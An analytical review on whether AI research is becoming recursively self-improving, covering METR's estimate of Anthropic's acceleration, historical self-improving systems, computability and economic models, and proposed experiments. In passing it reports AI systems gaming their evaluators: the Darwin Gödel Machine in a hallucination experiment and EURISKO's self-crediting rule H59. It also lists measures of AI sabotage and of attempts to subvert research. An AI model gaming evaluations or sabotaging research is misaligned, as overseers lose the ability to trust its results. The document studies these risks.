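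Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge rival work on their own question harshly. Still, the contrast with A-Evolve-Training fits the pattern in self-play and self-training. The agents nearly matched people when they could measure their improvement with a score, but failed when they had to convince an expert that their work answered the question.

### Anthropic's twofold criterion

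Anthropic's criterion for whether AI has dramatically accelerated its research is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is attributable to AI. A jump from one unusually good model does not count as sustained. Speed gained from more staff, more computing power or a lucky idea is not attributable to AI, so applying the criterion requires estimating how fast the company would have moved without its models.

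Nobody can observe that directly, so Anthropic has relied on indicators such as staff surveys and the growth of its models' benchmark scores. In September 2026 it found that it had not met the criterion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was closer to a factor of 2 than its public wording implied. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible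 that the overall speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement is therefore about whether the models were a few per cent above or below the threshold, and nobody can measure the relevant quantity that precisely.

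### METR's eleven weeks

METR began its larger assessment on 12 August and finished on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held some fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

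METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

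The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

The ratio depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason, according to METR, is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. For example, if the company's models appeared to gain 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If the earlier rate was really 13.6, the ratio would be 1.4. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

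The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. According to thezvi, the chart with these internal models included does not fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, though someone looking only at public models could see that pattern.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess, which Bot Mutiny reports as perhaps 80%, is that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. We can use that guess to compare the assessment with Anthropic's criterion. If AI deserves a share *s* of the extra speed, and the overall pace is *r* times the old one, then

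pace with only AI's contribution = 1 + *s* × (*r* − 1)

| Overall pace, compared with the earlier rate | Where the figure comes from | Pace with only AI's contribution, if *s* is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's range | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | Index with all developers' models | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | Index with Anthropic's models | 1.72 |
| 2 | METR's overall judgement | 1.80 |
| 3 | High end of METR's range | 2.60 |

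If AI accounted for 80% of the speedup, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI alone accounted for a doubling. METR's central estimates fall slightly short of that. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, judging from the assessment and the company's own safety policy.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't see most of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying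 that describing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promises a report with Anthropic's analysis in the following weeks.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A doubled pace would be a major change, but it could happen without the process becoming self-sustaining. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 20 in the past year because of AI assistance. If the assistance stays equally useful, they will keep gaining 20 points a year. If each year's better models double the pace again, they will gain 40 points next year and 80 the year after. If the easy uses of AI are running out, the gain may fall back towards 10. All three cases start with a gain of 10 followed by a gain of 20, which is roughly what METR has measured.

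Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining process. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similarly sceptical view from the laboratories' own charts, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's evidence from unreleased models partly counters Naam's view, because it shows faster progress that does not appear in public charts. But it covers a different company, and mostly tasks that a computer can grade. It is also consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, since progress can double in speed while the feedback remains too weak to sustain further acceleration.

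METR found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will speed up again. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more data, and it says it may be missing important ones. Because the finding is about what could happen next, it can't be used to calculate a feedback ratio, which requires gains that have already occurred.

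Outside inputs make that ratio hard to extract even from the internal data. Training compute kept growing, though no faster than before. If it supplied 5 of the old 10 points a year and still supplies 5 of the new 20, the contribution from everything else has tripled from 5 points to 15, and removing compute would make the acceleration look stronger. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and those agents need computing power. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI is therefore also due to the money that pays for the agents.

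Some of that money comes from selling the models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. More revenue buys more computing power, which helps the companies build better models to sell. Whether this counts as feedback depends on what we include in the system. The money is an outside input if the system is Claude alone, but if it is Anthropic as a whole, the loop produces some of the money and investors also supply some.

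Anthropic argues that the gains would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems. Major ideas such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. This argument is a strong reply to El Louadi's point that people designed all the recent architectures.

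It is a weaker argument for compounding. Suppose AI makes part of the research 12 times as fast, as some staff report, and leaves the rest at its old speed. The overall pace doubles if the faster part used to take about 55% of the time. Making that part infinitely fast would raise the pace only to 2.2 times the original. To go further, AI would have to take over some of the remaining 45%. The automation index rose from February to August, which suggests AI is taking over more of the work, though not necessarily the parts that hold up progress. Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

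Of El Louadi's three conditions, the laboratories come closest to meeting "open-ended". No single benchmark defines a better Claude, and Anthropic can change its goals as its models improve. If METR's estimate is right, the acceleration has also lasted about a year and continued through several internal models, so it did not plateau after one or two cycles. It began around October 2025, a month before El Louadi's paper, so his data could hardly have shown it.

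His claim still holds for autonomous self-improvement. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. People still choose the research directions, supervise the work that Claude leads and buy the computers. But the speed at which Anthropic improves its models recently doubled, and the models themselves are probably responsible for most of that increase. This makes the unqualified claim in his table much harder to maintain.

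## What limited each case

Here are the answers to the five questions for each of the main cases.

| Case | What it improves | Does the ability to improve rise? | Evaluator | Outside inputs that grew | Cycles and gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler bootstrapping | The speed of its own machine code | No, it finds no new methods | A file comparison, tests and a clock | None during the build | One useful cycle, then no gain |
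| Chip design | The chips that run the design software | Yes, but too slowly to offset harder problems | Simulations, factory tests and customers | Researchers, more than 18-fold, and factory spending | About 25 doublings; shrinking gains with a fixed staff |
| EURISKO | Its own heuristics | Yes, on a small scale | Simulations, protected scoring code and Lenat | Lenat's reviews and redesigns | Many changes, but no record of gains per cycle |
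| AlphaGo Zero | The network that guides its search | It produces better training games, but its learning method stays the same | The rules of Go | None during a run | Up to about 1,160 batches, with shrinking gains |
| Self-rewarding language models | The model's weights | Perhaps; grading improved slightly | The model itself | None apart from new prompts | Two cycles; the second gain was somewhat smaller |
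| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Yes, at carrying out changes | Programming benchmarks | Computing power | At least three rounds in the best line; no reliable ratio |
| Hyperagents | Its scaffold, including the part that plans changes | Yes, and the skill carried over to a new job | Benchmarks that people chose | Computing power | Levelled off within a few hundred iterations |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs used to train Gemini | Probably, but too little to measure | Timing tests, automatic checks and engineers | Google's staff and computing power | One measured gain of 1% |
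| Anthropic's research | The next Claude models | Probably | Benchmarks, staff and other Claude models | Computing power, staff and money | Pace roughly doubled; still running |

Three limits recur: an evaluator the system can't improve, a part of the system that stays fixed, and dependence on outside inputs. The laboratories' loop is still running, so we can say what it depends on but not what will stop it.

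### Which limit stopped which case

The compiler stopped improving because its source code doesn't change during a build. AlphaGo Zero could not change its learning method or network design, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its base model. EURISKO could edit most of its own code, but it rarely extended the format in which it stored heuristics, so Lenat had to extend it himself.

The evaluator was the main weakness of the self-rewarding models, but not of AlphaGo Zero, which used the rules of Go to determine who won. Benchmarks for coding agents are fairly reliable, but they run out of unsolved problems, as Polyglot nearly has.

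One remedy is to let the system improve its evaluator too. Chen and colleagues count at least five lines of work in 2026 that do this, for example by revising software tests along with the code they check. EURISKO's rule H59, which credited itself with other rules' discoveries, shows the danger of this. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the new methods prevent a system from confirming its own mistakes.

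The most encouraging evidence comes from A-Evolve-Training, the system that ran four rounds of post-training without people. Partway through, its candidates were setting record scores on its internal test without improving on the external target. The system detected this and began counting high internal scores against candidates. It had corrected a bad evaluator, but only by comparing it with the external target, which it couldn't change.

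Outside inputs mattered most in chip design and AlphaEvolve, where people supplied most of the ideas or chose the problems. A better evaluator wouldn't remove this dependence because, as Chen and colleagues point out, someone has to decide what is worth working on before anyone can check the result. Anthropic's staff still make most of those decisions, and the company also depends on buying more computing power.

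### Schaul's three conditions

These limits might be accidents of how people built the systems, or they might apply to any system that improves itself. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks how far an agent could improve in a closed system, with no new information from outside. An observer measures the agent's performance but can't send anything back in. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the agent can master any desired capability if it has:

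1. feedback that is informative enough and agrees with what the observer wants;
2. experience that covers a broad enough range of situations;
3. enough capacity and resources, such as memory and computing power.

His example is a closed system containing a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an agent that earns a point for each new proof. The agent can also propose intermediate results and reuse them. Over time it might build up enough mathematics to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem, without being given any new facts.

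AlphaGo Zero met all three conditions within Go. It had exact feedback, an opponent that improved as it did, and enough computing power for 29 million games. The self-rewarding models lacked reliable feedback, and models that collapse lose the breadth of experience they need.

Schaul considers feedback especially difficult because an agent can use it to correct its behaviour but not to discover that the feedback itself is wrong. In 2024 he judged that no existing method of training language models gave good enough feedback for a closed loop. Human ratings require people, and a model trained to imitate those ratings can be exploited.

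Schaul proposes giving the agent many narrow "language games", each with its own scoring rule, because it's easier to score one kind of task reliably than to score everything. But something still has to choose the games, and Schaul acknowledges that if the agent invents and selects them itself, that higher-level task has no well-defined feedback.

His paper is an argument rather than a proof, and it describes the conditions inconsistently, as sufficient for mastery in the abstract but necessary for self-improvement in the main text. They are also hard to use for prediction, because he gives no way to measure in advance how much feedback or experience is "enough". Even if a closed system needs all three, a laboratory isn't closed, because it can run experiments and learn from its customers.

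Schaul argues more generally that an agent's fixed structure limits its eventual performance. Making some of that structure editable can raise that limit but not lower it, because the agent could always restore the old settings. In practice, the agent might learn badly and never reach the higher limit. The Hyperagents experiments support his view, since skill at improvement carried over to a new job only when the agents could edit the part that planned the changes.

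Some part will always stay fixed, if only the laws of physics. Chip makers are already close to a physical limit, with transistors that Thorstad says are only ten times as wide as a typical atom. But the compiler and the coding agents stopped at much lower limits, and people had chosen which parts to keep fixed. Most of the limits in the table were therefore not necessary.

### What computability theory rules out

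No evaluator can correctly judge every change to a program. Suppose a change lets a program answer a question it used to get wrong, but only after running another program to the end. The change is an improvement if the other program eventually stops, but it makes the first program useless if the other never stops. To judge every such change correctly, an evaluator would have to determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

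*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies results of this kind to test suites, reward models and automated reviewers. It argues that a better test alone cannot close the gap. Searching for promising changes instead of certifying them doesn't help either if whatever proposes the changes can adapt to the evaluator.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the changed program for a limited time and judging only what it observes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* allows for this when the number of proposals is also finite, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a time limit for the same reason. The evaluators in the table already make limited checks like this. The theorem explains why they can't guarantee that every change is an improvement, but not why any of the loops stopped.

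*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also discusses the Löbian obstacle. A consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness, so it can't fully certify a successor. This is a serious problem for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which relies on proofs, but not for agents that rely on tests.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* also proves a limit on the whole system, including its evaluator. A system that revises itself using only a given resource, such as a database, can answer only the yes-or-no questions that a fixed program could answer with the same resource and unlimited time and memory. This holds even if the system keeps changing how it improves itself, because each revision is itself a computation. A single fixed program could therefore simulate the original system, carry out every revision, and give the final version's answer.

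Practical gains could still be very large, because a system's class doesn't depend on its speed. A chess program that plays well in seconds is in the same class as one that plays perfectly by checking every possible game, even though the second would never finish its first move. The paper's example is a system that stores more and more answers in a table. The range of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit, but its class stays the same.

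In one of the paper's experiments, a learner worked out an unknown rule by asking a teacher questions, and could revise the program that chose the questions. After the mix of inputs changed, it could guarantee the answers to an average of 50% of inputs during learning, compared with 9% for a learner that couldn't revise its program. A simple method for choosing the most useful next question did slightly better, at 53%, with far less computation.

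Chen and colleagues cite an earlier version of the theorem as evidence against the qualitative jump in capability that many accounts of recursive self-improvement assume. But Good's argument doesn't require a machine to leave its computational class. If human thinking is computable, the theorem applies to scientists too, and it hasn't stopped them from making progress.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

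Thorstad's main argument is that each improvement takes longer to find than the last. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law has also required a growing research effort.

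He argues that AI researchers won't escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the people working on them. He concedes that part of the decline comes from the growing amount a researcher has to know, which AI systems handle well. He also accepts that self-improvement might take AI somewhat beyond its present level, but doubts that it could continue through many orders of magnitude.

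One reply comes from Ord's equations, in which the number of AI researchers grows as each one needs less computing power to run. In chip design, doubling the power of a chip did not double the number of engineers. If AI research became harder at the same rate as chip design, each doubling of efficiency would require about 13% more work than the last, but it would also let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If those researchers didn't duplicate one another's work, the next doubling would take a little over half as long. Progress would slow down only if each doubling took more than twice as much work as the one before.

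Ord adds that a model of this kind may understate the possible growth, because it accounts for researchers becoming cheaper but not more intelligent. But AI research might also get harder much faster than chip design did. Thorstad's examples show that research productivity usually falls, but they don't establish whether it would fall fast enough to cancel the growth in AI labour.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, including in chess and Go ratings. For games, this conclusion depends on measuring performance in Elo points. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a player's odds of winning, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds.

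Thorstad is more persuasive about extrapolation. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single episode from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available.

### Whether research labour can replace computing power

Ord's calculation assumes that more AI researchers mean more research. But they also need computing power for experiments, and if that stays fixed, they may end up waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate how serious this problem would be. They combine computing power *K* and labour *L* into a measure of research effort:

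*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ sets the relative weight of computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for fixed computing power, but if σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however much labour a laboratory adds.

The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows while computing power stays the same, assuming the two inputs start at the same level and have equal weight.

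| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |
| 0.89 | 7.3 times | about 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

When σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion requires growing AI labour to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, as in Ord's equations. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. But the ceiling may still be high. At a σ of 0.89, research effort could increase 325-fold, far more than any laboratory has reported.

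In Whitfill and Wu's model, computing power per employee rises by σ% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. They estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, so labour and computing power appeared to be good substitutes.

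Their other model uses the number of experiments instead of the amount of computing power. As the best models grow, testing an idea at nearly full scale takes more computation, so an experiment can become more expensive even while computation gets cheaper. This model gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

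Neither estimate is very reliable, because both come from only 27 yearly observations of the companies. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently as a check, the first model's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below the dividing line of 1.

The second model has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much on it as on training. That assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments at the same level every year. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation they fitted, so their estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices at a given level of training compute. They acknowledge that the result "could be badly wrong".

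The models differ in whether they assume small experiments can replace large ones. If a good researcher can predict from a small test what will work in a full-sized AI model, better AI researchers could make much more progress with the same computers, but if ideas have to be tried at full scale, those researchers will mostly have to wait for the large experiments.

Both models hold computing power fixed, but laboratories buy more every year. A shortage could therefore make their progress depend on buying more computing power without stopping it. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration is some evidence that research labour can speed up progress by itself. But even with an elasticity close to 0.5, the pace could double once, but not again.

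## What evidence would show a real instance

An experiment that could prove El Louadi's claim wrong would make it easier to settle. In most cases so far, either researchers measured only one gain, or something besides the models also changed. The most direct test would be to give successive generations of a model the same job of producing a better successor, and compare the gains each one produces.

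### The generation experiment

The procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers choose a starting model, generation 0, and fix a computing budget, a time limit and an amount of human help.
2. Generation 0 uses these to produce generation 1. It may change the training method, the data, the scaffold or anything else it can reach.
3. Evaluators who don't know which generation they are testing measure the improvement on new tasks.
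4. Generation 1 gets the same budget, time and help to produce generation 2, and so on.

The score should have no upper limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, suggests measuring the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, at fixed prices. A gain of 10% can then mean that the new model does 10% more research for the same money. The budget should fix the amount of computing power rather than the number of agents, so that a more efficient model can run more copies of itself.

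Suppose the first three gains are 10%, 9% and 7%. The feedback ratios are about 0.9 and 0.8, so the process is fading. If the gains are instead 10%, 12% and 15%, both ratios are about 1.2, so feedback is above 1 over the range tested.

These gains don't show whether the later models are better researchers, because each one also faces a harder problem after generation 0 has made the easy improvements. The researchers should also let generation 1 work on the original model and generation 0 work on generation 1. In the growing case, the results might look like this.

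| | Gain from improving generation 0 | Gain from improving generation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 does the research | 10% | 8% |
| Generation 1 does the research | 15% | 12% |

Generation 1 gains 1.5 times as much as generation 0 from either starting point, and the harder problem cuts each model's gain by a fifth. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.8 gives the feedback ratio of 1.2. In the fading case, generation 1 might be only 1.2 times as good a researcher, while the harder problem cuts gains by a quarter. The ratio would then be 0.9, but this would still be recursive self-improvement. If the two rows of the table were the same, the new model would be no better at research, and the experiment would support El Louadi's argument.

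To test his narrower claim, the researchers would have to let the models run without human help after the start and choose what to work on. People would still write the tasks that measure progress, so a strict reader could deny that the process was open-ended.

The main obstacle to gathering this evidence is that training a leading model takes months. Researchers could use small models, or limit the changes to post-training, as A-Evolve-Training did. But the results might not carry over to large models, a problem Anthropic's agents ran into in their safety research.

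### How many cycles would be persuasive

Suppose repeated runs measure each gain with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The rise from 10% to 15% is then 3.5 times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall from 10% to 7% is only about twice its standard error. If the standard error of each gain were 2 points, neither change would be convincing.

Keeping only the highest-scoring candidate can also create a false trend. If each score has an error of 1 point and a model picks the top scorer from 10 equally good candidates, luck adds about 1.5 points to the apparent gain. If a later, more efficient model tests 100 candidates on the same budget, luck adds about 2.5 points. The gains would appear to grow even if no candidate was an improvement. Testing each chosen successor again on fresh tasks removes this bias.

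Even with perfect measurement, three cycles span only a small range of improvement. Gains of 10%, 12% and 15% multiply to a 42% improvement, about half a doubling. If the first gain is 10% and the feedback ratio stays at 1.2, five cycles double the research a model does for the same money, and ten cycles multiply it by about 12. With a ratio of 1, ten cycles multiply it by 2.6, and with a ratio of 0.8, by only 1.5.

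Any cut-off is a judgement, but five cycles that together doubled the system's research ability, with a similar result in a second run, would be good evidence that the ratio exceeded 1 in that range. Ten cycles and a tenfold improvement would be much stronger evidence of a lasting process, because the models would have had to keep finding improvements long after the easy ones were gone.

No number of cycles would prove that the process had no limit at all. A standard equation for growth with a ceiling, which Ord uses as an example, can be written as

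rate of growth = *r* × *A* × (1 − *A*/*M*)

where *A* is the current level, *M* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate far below it. If the ceiling is 1,000, a system that has grown from 1 to 10 is growing only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. Few experiments could detect that difference.

### Better researchers against harder problems

Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, combines the two effects in the table into what he calls a recursive reproduction number:

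*R* = χ × *a* / σ

Here *a* is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next model after testing, review and training. σ is how much harder further progress becomes after each 1% improvement. If *a* is 2, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.8, then *R* is 1.25.

The effect of a small improvement grows from cycle to cycle when *R* is above 1 and fades when *R* is below 1. The generation experiment would estimate *R* directly. *R* is about 1.8 (log 1.5 divided by log 1.25) in the growing case and about 0.6 in the fading case. *R* differs from the feedback ratio, but in Burtsev's model with equal cycles, both cross 1 at the same point.

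In his basic model, adding staff and computers speeds up progress without changing *R*, so fast progress isn't sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback. It isn't necessary either, because the amplification can be slow. If *R* is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next round of research, a small lead takes at least about two years to double, however many researchers the laboratory adds.

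*R* can also rise above 1 for a while and then fall back. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, AI contributions pass through the development process more easily as the models improve, but the room for further progress shrinks. *R* starts at 0.75, is above 1 from about 11% to 30% of the way to the limit, and then declines. An experiment would find self-amplifying feedback only within that stretch, so the range of improvement it covers matters as much as the number of cycles.

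Feedback can matter even when *R* stays below 1. In one such scenario, it cuts the time to a distant capability threshold from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose the settings for these scenarios to illustrate the possibilities, since nobody has good estimates of *a*, χ or σ.

Even accurate values for one company could be misleading, because laboratories learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.8 from their own work and gain a further 0.3 from improvements at the other. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have an *R* of 1.1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, derives a similar condition for two sectors of AI development that improve each other. Each sector falls short of sustaining itself by some amount, and growth sustains itself if the product of these shortfalls is smaller than the product of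 the sectors' effects on each other. In the laboratory example, the shortfalls are 0.2 each and the effects are 0.3 each, so the condition is met because 0.04 is smaller than 0.09. The condition takes the strength of each effect as given, so the effects still have to be measured.

### Subtracting the known inputs

Burtsev notes that existing tests of research skill don't yet measure how much a better AI researcher speeds up later AI development. The main alternative to an experiment is growth accounting, a method economists use to divide growth among its causes. It subtracts the progress that added computing power, staff and data would have produced anyway.

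Suppose a company's best model improves in a year as much as it would have with 24 times the training compute, but the company used only four times as much. Better methods must account for the remaining factor of six. Some of that factor may come from hiring more researchers, buying more computers for experiments and obtaining better data, rather than from AI's contribution to the research. Subtracting estimates for these leaves a remainder that includes both AI's contribution and every error in the calculation.

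Calculating a feedback ratio requires at least two such remainders. If methods improved sixfold in one year and ninefold in the next, the second gain would be about 1.2 times the first on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1, which means no progress, to 50, which is more than twice the central estimate on a logarithmic scale. These estimates are too uncertain to reliably distinguish a sixfold year from a ninefold one.

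Gains from better methods are also hard to separate from gains from more computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM, an older type of network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that already used Transformers could therefore quadruple its advantage over the old method by training on a larger scale, without discovering anything.

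A randomised trial would largely separate a model's contribution to research from the effects of extra staff time and computing power. A laboratory could randomly assign research projects to its newest model or last year's, with the same staff time and computing power for each. The difference in results would show how much more the newer model helps research, but not how quickly further improvements are getting harder to find.

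### Fourteen measures of automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what the effects have been.

| Source | What a company would measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare on them; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; signs of misaligned behaviour; the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance |
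| Surveys | Staff views of how much AI helps; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Company data | The number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI systems may do without approval |

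Several of these are mainly about whether people can still supervise the work. Some could help estimate a feedback ratio, especially in combination, though none is itself such a ratio.

Computing's share of research spending, for example, can rise with or without automation. If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff one year, then $18 billion and $2 billion the next, computing's share rises from 75% to 90%. AI may have taken over work that people used to do, or the company may have paid for a larger training run. Data on how the company divides its computing power would help separate these explanations, because automation should increase the computation used by its own research agents. Comparing that with the computation used to serve customers would help account for the company's general growth.

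The number of researchers is harder to interpret. As AI takes over their work, a company might need fewer of them, or it might hire more because people who can do the remaining tasks become more valuable. Chan and colleagues warn that progress could speed up sharply when AI takes over the last bottleneck, even if the measures change only slightly. For example, if AI does 95% of the work instantly, research can go at most 20 times as fast, but at 99% the limit is 100 times.

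Most of the 14 also record automation only after it has happened. Companies would have to decide in advance which results would change their plans. Anthropic has published several measures of this kind, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the company has not proposed values that would trigger limits.

### A test for runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a statistical test for a much stronger claim, that AI capability is on course to reach infinity in a finite time. It uses data that AI companies already collect, such as benchmark results and power use. If *I* is the level of capability, they consider growth of at least

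rate of growth = *a* × *I*^*p*

where *a* is a positive constant. If *p* stays above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. If *p* is 1 or less and *a* stays bounded, it doesn't.

To estimate *p*, an analyst plots the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of the level and finds the slope over a moving window. Evidence of runaway growth requires a slope reliably above 1, at a time when limits on power, memory and data transfer aren't holding the system back. Jafari and colleagues also give a formula for the number of observations needed:

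*m* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *s*² / (*d*² × *w*²)

Here *s* is the noise in the logarithm of the growth rate, *w* is the spread of the logarithm of capability over the window, and *d* is how far *p* exceeds 1. The *z* values set the error rates, and for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the first factor is about 6.2. If *s* is 0.3, *w* is 0.5 and the true value of *p* is 1.2, the test needs about 56 independent observations, far more than the number of models a laboratory releases in a year. If the observations cover twice the range, *w* doubles and the test needs only 14.

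Jafari and colleagues certify that there is no runaway if the test does not find *p* above 1 and there is evidence that the physical limits hold. But in the first example, with ten observations, the test would miss a true *p* of 1.2 almost three-quarters of the time.

The test also depends on where the capability scale starts. Suppose capability is 10, then 20, then 40, so that the gains are 10 and 20. The growth rate doubles when the level doubles, so the slope is 1. If we add 10 points to every level, the gains stay the same but the slope becomes 1.7, and if we subtract 5 points, it becomes 0.6. Jafari and colleagues say that their results don't depend on this choice, which is true of whether a curve reaches infinity but not of the slope in a finite window. Their standard scale sets capability to zero at a reference date, where its logarithm is undefined.

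Even a correctly measured slope above 1 doesn't establish runaway growth. Ord gives the example of a system that grows at a rate of *A* × log *A*. Its slope is always above 1, at about 1.14 when *A* is 1,000 and 1.07 when *A* is a million. The system grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. The slope also doesn't show what caused the growth, which might have come from investors paying for more computers.

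### What could look like feedback

Growth in the amount of code produced is weak evidence of feedback. Even a real rise in productivity may come from staff learning to use their tools, just as Lenat gained a year's experience between EURISKO's two tournaments.

Higher scores from a fixed evaluator may show only that a system has become better at the test, or at gaming it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did in its hallucination experiment. Chen and colleagues mention "scientific amnesia", in which a system's results improve from one research campaign to the next while it accumulates no knowledge of research methods. Those results would look like evidence that the system was becoming a better researcher.

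Growth in computing power can produce the same illusion. Suppose each doubling of computing power brings a 10% gain and the models contribute nothing to their own development. A company that multiplies its computing power by 2, then 2.3, then 2.8 will get gains of about 10%, 12% and 15%. In the generation experiment, where computing power stays fixed, the same gains would show strong feedback.

### What could hide it

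Real feedback can also go unnoticed. Scores level off on a nearly solved test even if development is speeding up, and companies may never publish their most advanced work. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic depended heavily on unreleased models.

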